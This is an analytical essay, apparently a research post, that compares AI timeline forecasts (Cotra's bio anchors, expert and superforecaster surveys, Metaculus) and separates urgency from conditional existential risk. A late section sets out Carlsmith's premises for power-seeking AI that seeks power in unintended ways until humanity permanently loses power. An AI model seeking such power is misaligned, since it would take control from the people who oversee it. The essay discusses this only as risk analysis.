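- Deep learning, the use of large many-layered neural networks, had kept improving with scale. She had expected that, so it counted for only a little.
- Scores on some benchmarks had risen notably faster than forecasters had predicted.
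- Her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar was nearly ten times too low. With her own growth assumptions, a tenfold correction is worth about two and a half years.

Some evidence pushed Cotra toward later dates. Companies had turned language models into useful products more slowly than she had expected. DeepMind's Chinchilla finding had the same effect, which puzzled several readers. Her method fixes the size of the model by analogy with the brain, so a finding that a model of that size needs more data makes training more expensive. For someone who asks instead how to reach a given level of ability, the same finding makes training cheaper. The second approach has more to recommend it, since a transformative model doesn't need to be exactly as large as a brain.

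Readers also found it odd that the new forecast gave transformative AI a nearly 4% chance of arriving each year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that the boom in spending could not last forever. If tens of billions of dollars on a single training run had not produced transformative AI, spending could no longer multiply every few years, and the cumulative chance of success would rise more slowly. One reader pointed out that she would still have to be rather sure that the slowdown would come close to 2040.

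So only some of the ten-year shift was a response to new AI systems. The top two considerations on her list were changes in how she pictured the job an AI would have to do, and she could have made both changes in 2020.

Cotra acknowledged biases that could have pushed her in either direction. She had a motive to change her published forecast too little, because a big change would make people doubt her earlier judgement. But most of her friends and colleagues believed in short timelines, which justified their decision, and hers, to stake their careers on AI risk. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late. Most economists and AI researchers would probably have called them too early, but she almost never heard that. She also spent her time imagining worlds where AI moves fast and hardly any imagining slow ones. She thought the new forecast should in theory favour funding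 AI over areas such as biorisk, but expected little practical effect.

### Where the forecast went wrong

Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has a large following among longtermists, returned to the report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found that its structure had held up well because AI had improved since 2020 mainly through developers using more computation and using it more efficiently, as Cotra assumed. But she had underestimated the speed of progress, and her median was about twenty years too late by the standards of 2026, when most forecasts ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

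Tom Davidson, who wrote a successor to the model for Open Philanthropy, defined effective compute as software quality multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by the dollars spent on the largest training run. His model also let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against measurements from Epoch AI, and Alexander applied the results to Cotra's forecast. Effective compute had grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 that the forecasts had assumed. The largest error was in algorithms. The forecasts assumed they improved by about 30% a year, but the measured figure was about 200%.

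The largest training runs of 2020 were about 12 orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's range. Growth of 3.6 times a year covers 0.56 orders of magnitude annually and would close that gap in about 22 years, in 2042. Growth of 10.7 times a year covers 1.03 and would close it in about 12 years, in 2032. This calculation simplifies Cotra's model a good deal, because she used a spread of requirements, not a single number, and her spending trend slows once it reaches its ceiling.

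The 3.6 figure leads to 2042, while Cotra's median was 2050. It may have been confused with the yearly growth of raw computation, before any gain from better algorithms, which is also 3.6 in Epoch's data. *Takeoff speeds update*, which is very probably Crox's original post, says that Davidson's original model assumed growth of about 2.5 times a year and that the measured rate was about 12. Cotra's own long-run settings also multiply out to about 2.5. At that rate, 12 orders of magnitude take about 30 years, which ends in 2050, matching her median. Her forecast was therefore probably further from the measured trend than Alexander's comparison suggests. On this baseline, slow algorithms explain perhaps three-fifths of the gap, and most of the rest comes from raw computation growing faster than she assumed.

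Cotra was right about some aspects of hardware. *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that the FLOP per second a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years, which matches her assumption. Her guess of a $1 billion training run by 2025 also looks good, since Dario Amodei said in 2024 that leading developers would probably spend close to that on a single run that year. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had expected about $35 million, and they expected hardware prices to fall more slowly than she did, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Neither Cotra nor Davidson accounted for companies keeping their chips working on a single model for longer.

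Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part she had studied least. Her evidence came mostly from the image-classifier study, and later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, than on the hardest ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier was easy by 2019. She also rounded down the study's rate of progress. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, which amounts to growth in efficiency of about 1.7 times a year, but she used about 1.3. The rounding accounts for about three-tenths of her error on algorithms, and the rest came from her data.

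Later estimates seem to support the measured rate, though not its exact value. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more.

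Faster growth was only one of two changes that produced a date of about 2030. *Takeoff speeds update* also judged that AI systems could already automate roughly 1% to 10% of research and development tasks, and lowered the computation needed for AGI from 10^36 to about 10^32 effective FLOP. At growth of 12 times a year, that reduction brings the date forward by nearly four years. The judgement about automation is much less certain than the data on computation, so the case for "about 2030" is weaker than the case for "well before 2050".

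### How the critics fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the method. He thought evolution and AI laboratories work so differently that the computation one used is no guide to what the other would need. He also expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant, just as new ideas made aeroplanes possible in 1920 that no amount of money could have bought in 1900. If the existing approach would take until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find a better one first. He now looks right to have expected transformative AI well before 2050, but the new approach he expected has not appeared. Alexander counts one real break in the trend since 2020, the arrival around 2024 of models that use extra computation to reason before they answer, but he does not think it is large enough to be the new paradigm Yudkowsky meant. Yudkowsky's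 argument was also hard to refute, because the early arrival of transformative AI would support it whether the method was old or new.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected more narrowly that an elaborate model rested on one or two crude assumptions. He mainly criticised its reliance on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation. He argued that if the trend continues for ever, a computer will obviously be large enough one day. Astral Codex Ten points out that AI seems on course to reach that point before the trend breaks down, so this worry has not mattered much. Almost in passing, nostalgebraist also noted that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress largely on a single study of image classifiers, and this was the assumption that failed.

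In an imaginary dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote, Open Philanthropy replies to worries about that term by saying that the model is not very sensitive to algorithmic progress. Within the range Cotra considered, that is true. With the same 12 orders of magnitude and her hardware and spending trends, the crossing takes 32 years if the compute requirement halves every three years, and 28 or 29 if it halves every two. The model seemed insensitive because nobody had tried a rate as high as the true one. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the crossing takes 16 years, and the date moves from about 2050 to 2036 with nothing else changed.

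Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, came closest to identifying the problem before it was obvious. He thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, and he objected that she had used single values instead of ranges for the pace of algorithmic progress and for hardware prices. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he estimated that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. The comparison is not quite fair to Cotra because he had two more years of data, but his point about ranges did not depend on that data. Even with the same central guess, a wide range for algorithmic progress would have put much more probability on the 2020s and 2030s.

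Alexander found that the strangest parts of the report barely affect its forecast. Deleting every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days changes little, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. He wondered whether this was good design or luck. Some critics have since argued that Open Philanthropy was wrong to let the report guide its actions, which is a different complaint from saying the report got the date wrong.

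### Progress in 2026

If effective compute has grown 10.7 times a year since GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train, then the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to around 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is past the median of the lifetime anchor, and no AI has yet made the economy grow ten times as fast, so the 5% weight Cotra gave that anchor looks about right. If growth keeps up, training runs would reach the short-horizon median in about two years and the medium-horizon median around 2032. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, and that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had grown 4.6 times.

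Forecasters can now also measure AI ability directly. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On coding tasks, these horizons have been doubling every few months. Astral Codex Ten wrote in February 2026 that models could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and were about to reach tasks that take a full day.

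METR's horizon is the length of the jobs a trained model can do, whereas Cotra's is the length of the examples a model must learn from. A model that handles day-long jobs after training mostly on much shorter ones would be evidence for Cotra's short horizon. Alexander thinks years-long horizons are probably unnecessary, because most human projects divide into parts that take less than a year.

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular AI forecasts, has used METR's data to build a successor to Cotra's model. Cotra asked how much computation a brain-like model would need. The group instead uses time horizons to estimate the effective compute required for an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group has guessed that AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few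 months, though not necessarily as METR measures it, before it could seriously speed up its own development. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, which a model with a 24-hour horizon would reach in fewer than three doublings.

Cotra's timelines have shortened again since 2022. In a later exchange with other forecasters, she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032 for a milestone well short of transformative AI as she defined it in 2020. Her 2020 model gave transformative AI about a 5% chance by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032. Because the milestones differ, her estimate has risen by less than the fivefold difference suggests.

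## Surveys of AI researchers and superforecasters

The forecasts of Cotra, Karnofsky and the Metaculus crowd may be partly based on one another. AI researchers and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments on near-term questions) offer a more independent check. Both groups shortened their timelines after 2020, but later than Cotra and the Metaculus crowd did.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

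Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led the main series of surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 wave, which contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports a second wave, which contacted about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences and closed on August 3, 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 wave, which extended the survey to authors from six conferences and journals.

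Each wave included two questions about human-level AI. Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. Both definitions are stricter than Müller and Bostrom's 2014 definition, so they should produce later dates.

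Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The survey team fits a smooth curve to each person's points and averages the curves.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
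| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Most questions went to a random part of the sample, so the dates come from fewer people than the total who responded. The 2016 and 2022 dates for full automation come from only 97 and 202 people, so the move to a later date in 2022 may be noise.

### No change after GPT-3, then 13 years at once

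Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year. Evidently, neither GPT-3, released midway through that period, nor the models that moved Metaculus forecasts in the spring of 2022 changed researchers' forecasts much. By the time researchers responded that summer, the median on the weak Metaculus question had fallen from 2042 to about 2029, while researchers still gave 2060.

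A 2019 survey, taken between the two waves, fits this picture. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked machine learning researchers about an easier milestone, machines that together can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Hadshar lists their median date as also 2060 (*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 2023).

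Over the next 14 months, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that interval. The wider sample does not explain the change, because respondents from the original two conferences answered much like everybody else in 2023. The date for full automation also fell, by 48 years, but about half of that fall only reversed the doubtful rise since 2016.

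Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in both 2022 and 2023, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling song. The expected date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Part of the reason is that researchers already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so those dates could not have moved 13 years earlier. But the contrast also suggests that researchers changed their minds more about how general AI systems would become than about any one skill.

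The dates for a 10% chance, which matter more to a funder than the medians, hardly moved. In 2016 the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2025. Karnofsky's forecast that year had a later date, 2036, even though it was for transformative AI, an easier milestone. By 2023 the researchers' 10% date was 2027. So AI researchers had given longtermists a reason to take the near term seriously before any of the forecasts moved earlier.

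About five in six of the researchers didn't reply, and those who did may not be representative. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that the invitations don't mention risk, that most respondents are paid, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. AI Impacts also found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a representative sample would probably give slightly earlier dates. The regional difference was much larger in 2016, when researchers from Asia expected it in 30 years and those from North America in 74, than in 2023, when researchers from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else.

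Grace ran a fourth wave in 2024, but its results still seem to be unpublished, so this series does not show whether researchers' forecasts kept shifting after 2023.

### Why all jobs take decades longer than all tasks

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet in all three waves the date for all jobs came more than 60 years after the date for all tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why, and they suggest several possible causes:

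- Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Before they give a date for full automation, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that they think machines will take over last. Thinking about hard cases may push their dates back.
- Respondents may associate jobs, but not tasks, with physical work.
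- Respondents may be thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

Asked about the last job to be automated, respondents most often named computer and mathematical occupations, followed by scientific ones. This counts somewhat against the explanation based on physical work. The effect of thinking about hard cases seems more plausible, since a person who has just pictured the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date than one who has thought about "every task" in the abstract.

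The question format also affects the answers. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities and supply the years, and the other half get fixed years and supply the probabilities. Both formats ask for the same probability curve, but in 2023 the median wait for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The drop is still likely to be real, because both surveys gave the two formats equal weight. Even the 34-year answer gives a date of 2057, which is earlier than the 2022 median for the two formats combined.

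The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data by pooling the questions about tasks and jobs and taking the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the average, which gave a median date of 2073. He also found that news reports and other summaries had repeated the date for tasks far more often than the later date for jobs, so most people who know only one date from the survey know the one for tasks.

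The difference is even larger for the near term. The original method gives a 20% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2031, while Adamczewski's version, which combines the questions about tasks and jobs, doesn't reach 20% until 2048. The minority of researchers who think human-level AI is likely soon affect the average but have little effect on the median. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was the better choice, and a funder who doesn't know which researchers to trust has good reason to prefer the average. Pooling the two questions is easier to defend, since they describe nearly the same event. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' forecasts changed in 2023 than evidence of when AGI will come.

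### Superforecasters and experts before ChatGPT

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and existential risk in general. Over four months, participants discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better. Because the accuracy of forecasts for dates as distant as 2060 can't be checked for decades, the organisers used reciprocal scoring on long-range questions, which rewards participants for predicting other forecasters' answers. Forecasting ended on October 31, a month before ChatGPT was released.

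One question asked when a single "advanced AI" system would pass four tests. Three come from the strict Metaculus question, and the fourth uses the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of that question's model Ferrari. Another question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| Forecasters | "Advanced AI", median | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
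|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| All experts | 2046 | 3% | 46% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI and only five answered the question about Bostrom, so a few different answers could have changed their figures a lot. About 30 superforecasters answered each question. On the day the tournament ended, the median on the strict Metaculus question was 2040. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' date was 20 years later, even though their question had easier criteria.

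The superforecasters had heard the longtermist case. Teams that argued for early dates cited Cotra's report, Karnofsky's forecasts, and the speed of recent progress. Teams that argued for late dates replied that these arguments put too much weight on the previous few years and that larger models might stop getting better without new breakthroughs. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%.

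In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. Someone can consistently expect AI to pass four tests by 2060 and doubt that it will replace most workers by 2070, but other answers are harder to reconcile. The superforecasters' median chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, and no single forecaster could consistently give both answers. Similarly, 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, though only about 26% had given it at least an even chance by 2070. The follow-up offered no reward for accuracy, which may explain some of the inconsistency, but the superforecasters clearly did not have firm views about AGI.

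### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included short-range questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The AI experts had given that result a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Language models also did much better than either group expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and comprehension of long texts. Across these four questions, the AI experts had given an average probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%.

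The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The superforecasters' caution about new technology made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

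These results cast more doubt on the superforecasters' date of 2060 than on the experts' date of 2046. But they cover only four questions about AI, and the forecasts on all four could have been wrong for the same reason, an underestimate of language models.

Later forecasts show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd has long argued for working on AI risk, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he also counted his own March 2025 forecast among those that were too slow.

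People who already expected AGI soon made better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose typical participant was a junior AI professional who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. The group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on benchmarks of AI research. This supports their judgement about the next year or so more than their views on 2040.

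### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

Since the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey wave of April and May 2026, which asked about AGI.

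The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is an easier milestone than high-level machine intelligence because it leaves out physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 if it happens.

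Those dates leave out the 20% chance that no such agreement comes this century. Including it would move the experts' median to about 2057. Agreement may also lag behind the technology, because panel members could argue about whether a system qualifies. In November 2025 a commenter under *Introducing LEAP* objected that the institute had reported the answer to a similar question as a plain probability. The institute then reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to judge that AI in 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario.

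The panel's views on AI's effect on the world may be more useful to a funder. In the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, members rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where electricity is an example of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, closing about half of the gap between the groups in nine months. In 2026, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. An impact as large as agriculture's is close to what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI. Many experts apparently think that AI could change the world that much before it can do every office job.

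The panel may still be underestimating the speed of progress. METR also measures the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In that spring wave, the median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. One model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

Forecasters who are closer to longtermism give much earlier dates. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. This means, roughly, that an AI company would rather rely on AI systems alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The earliest previous forecast from their group, the AI Futures Project, was Daniel Kokotajlo's 50% chance before 2029. The group moved its dates earlier mainly because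 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Automating AI research is much narrower than AGI as the panel defines it, so the 2027 and 2050 dates conflict less than they seem to. The panel also answered six months before METR's estimate came out.

### Who moved first

Longtermist forecasters shortened their timelines before outside experts did. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, the same month AI Impacts published a median of about 2060 from AI researchers. The researchers shortened theirs at some point in the following 14 months. Their 2023 answers imply a chance of very roughly 30% for high-level machine intelligence by 2036, not far below the 35% that Cotra had given transformative AI by that year. Superforecasters took longer still. They gave 2060 for advanced AI in October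 2022 and 2047 for AGI in spring 2026, but the size of their shift is uncertain because the question changed.

Longtermists' lead may mean that they read the evidence better or that they encouraged one another. Later events favour the first explanation, at least for the speed of progress, because the groups that expected the least from AI made the largest errors. But longtermists may also have been lucky, and some of the change in Cotra's forecast came from a new idea of what transformative AI would require, which the surveys did not cover.

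Until the middle of 2023, AI researchers in published surveys gave dates around 2060, so any money that longtermists moved toward AI because of shorter timelines was moved based on their own forecasts. From January 2024, when Grace and colleagues published the date of 2047, longtermists could also point to a large group of outsiders whose timelines had shortened, though those researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI had stayed at about 5%.

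## Urgency compared with a changed estimate of the risk

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can change while forecasts of how dangerous it will be stay the same, as happened among AI researchers in 2023. After 2020, one longtermist might have moved money toward AI because the same danger seemed nearer, and another because AGI seemed more dangerous than before, whenever it arrived. Shorter timelines directly explain only the first decision.

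### The formula and a worked example

A simple product separates the date from the danger:

AI risk by year T = probability of AGI by year T × conditional risk

Conditional risk is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, given that AGI has arrived. Urgency is the added reason to act now when AGI is expected sooner but conditional risk is unchanged.

Suppose, for illustration, that conditional risk is 10% and that Cotra's forecasts for transformative AI also apply to AGI. Between 2020 and 2022, she raised her estimate of the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and by 2050 from 50% to 60%.

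| | AI risk by 2036 | AI risk by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 dates, conditional risk 10% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 2022 dates, conditional risk 10% | 3.5% | 6% |
| 2020 dates, conditional risk 20% | 3% | 10% |
| 2022 dates, conditional risk 20% | 7% | 12% |

If only the timelines change, the risk by 2036 more than doubles, while the risk by 2050 rises by only a fifth. Shorter timelines mostly move probability from later years into nearer ones, so they matter a lot to a funder who counts the next 15 years and much less to one who counts the whole century. Doubling the conditional risk doubles the risk by every date. The two changes multiply, so someone who accepted both would raise their estimate of the risk by 2036 from 1.5% to 7%.

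Comparing someone's past and present risk estimates gives a rough way to tell what changed their mind. If their estimate of the risk from AI by 2036 has doubled but their estimate for the century has hardly changed, they probably just expect AGI sooner. If both estimates have doubled, they probably think AGI is more dangerous than they used to, unless they previously doubted that it would arrive this century.

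### Adding engineered pandemics

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years, a figure he restated in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. Spread evenly, that is about 0.033% a year, or 0.5% over the 16 years from 2020 to 2036. If the conditional risk from AI is 10%, AI is about 3 times as risky as pandemics by 2036 on Cotra's 2020 timelines, and about 6.5 times as risky on her 2022 timelines. By 2050 the pandemic risk is 1%, and the ratio rises only from 5 on her 2020 timelines to 6 on her 2022 timelines.

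The weakest assumption is that pandemic risk is spread evenly over the century. Todd's argument that bioengineering gets cheaper every year suggests that much of the risk lies later. If the yearly risk rose in a straight line from zero, the risk over the first 16 years would be less than 0.1%, and the ratio would go from about 18 to about 41. If instead half of the century's risk fell in the first 25 years, because defences took that long to build, the ratio would go from 1.4 to 3.3. The level of the ratio is therefore very uncertain, but Cotra's new dates multiply it by 2.3 whatever the pandemic figure is, as long as that figure stays the same.

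The 2026 forecasts show that the deadline matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in effect gave AGI a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, which puts AI risk at 2% and 4% by those dates, each about five times the pandemic risk from 2026 onward. The late-2026 median on the strict Metaculus question, April 2030, gives an AI risk of 5% in less than three and a half years, about 45 times the pandemic risk over the same period. Over the rest of the century, AI risk would be only about four times pandemic risk even if AGI were certain to arrive. A short deadline raises AI risk relative to pandemic risk because the formula concentrates AI risk around the arrival of AGI, while pandemic risk accumulates at the same slow rate every year.

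### What AI researchers thought of the danger

Surveys of AI researchers come close to measuring conditional risk. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divide 100% among its possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 10% for a merely bad one. The median for an extremely bad outcome was again 5% in 2022 and 2023. According to Grace and colleagues, the mean fell from 14% to 9% in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

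The fall in the mean is doubtful evidence that researchers as a whole became less worried, because it does not appear in the answers to more direct questions. Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their mean estimate was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and their median was 5% in both years. Others were asked the same question, but with human inability to control advanced AI named as the cause. Their median was 10% in both years, and their mean fell from 20.5% to 19.4%.

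These answers do not fit together well, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction and cannot be likelier than all of them combined. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Still, a change of wording doubled the median, which had not changed over 14 months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues cite a much larger effect from an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. People who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave far lower estimates.

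One common reason to fear AGI is that it might improve too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. The median respondent's estimate of the chance of explosive technological progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence also held steady, at 20% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. So AI researchers shortened their timelines in 2023 with little change in how dangerous they thought AGI would be, and in terms of the formula, the change was almost entirely in urgency.

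### Ord's estimates in 2020 and 2024

Longtermists quote Ord's estimates most often when comparing causes. In 2020 he put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total across all risks was 1 in 6. The AI figure allows for the possibility that AGI never arrives, so his estimate of the risk if AGI does arrive must have been above 10%. Ord cautions in *The Precipice* that the numbers show the right order of magnitude but are not precise, a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes at length.

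In his February 2024 talk, Ord said that none of the figures had moved very far. He thought climate risk was down, nuclear risk was up, and the picture was mixed for both pandemics and AI. Because he usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten, the AI figure could still have risen or fallen by half. The formula predicts little movement for someone who mainly changed when he expected AGI, since a 100-year window already includes most of the probability of AGI.

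His reasons are more informative than the unchanged numbers. When he wrote the book, the leading systems learned by playing games and had no information about human values. Language models are trained on roughly a trillion words of human writing, including many moral judgements, so he thought the hard part was now making an AI care about ethics rather than teaching it about ethics. Language models were also not inherently agents, so the threat he had described in the book did not apply directly. He thought their abilities might level off near the human level because they learn from text written by people.

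But he was very worried about the race between Microsoft and Google that began in 2023. He thought it would push AI laboratories into riskier releases and make it harder for them to stop if a system became too dangerous. He was glad that governments had become much more active. Since the talk, companies have turned language models into agents, as he had said people probably would, so one of his two main reassurances has weakened.

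On pandemics, he was encouraged by the development of several Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years, and by progress in sequencing unknown pathogens and cleaning indoor air. He was discouraged that Britain and the United States spent so little on preparing for the next pandemic, and that scientists continued research that makes pathogens more dangerous. He also expected language models to increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities.

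The disagreement over Ord's figures is much wider than any revision he has made. Fodor's *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that the exact size of the estimates matters because Ord's case depends on the present being a period of uniquely high risk. Fodor puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%, one twenty-thousandth of Ord's figure. A change in timelines that doubles the near-term risk is small compared with that gap.

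### Carlsmith's revision of 2022

One of Open Philanthropy's own researchers did raise his estimate substantially. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the chance of one kind of AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. He broke the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

- By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power works (65%).
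- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do very great damage, on the order of $1 trillion (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power.
- The loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

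The probabilities of the first four premises multiply to about 14%, and the last two bring the total down to about 5%. The first premise is a timeline forecast, and the other five give the risk if that forecast is correct. Dividing 5% by the first premise's 65% gives a conditional risk of nearly 8%.

In a note dated May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. The note gives no breakdown, but shorter timelines alone cannot explain the increase. If he had become certain that such systems would exist by 2070 and changed nothing else, the total would have reached only about 8%. He must also have come to think the systems at least 1.3 times as dangerous. His revision came a month after the steep fall in the Metaculus dates and half a year before ChatGPT, so a higher estimate of the danger was part of the thinking at Open Philanthropy before public interest in AI surged.

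Others who used Carlsmith's method got similar numbers. In the Alignment Newsletter, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he then corrected to about 4%. He considered the difference tiny compared with the uncertainty. According to the newsletter, 5% was a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, and Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points for this. The FTX Future Fund's published probabilities implied about 5.8% by 2070, according to a calculation by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute.

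### The tournament of 2022

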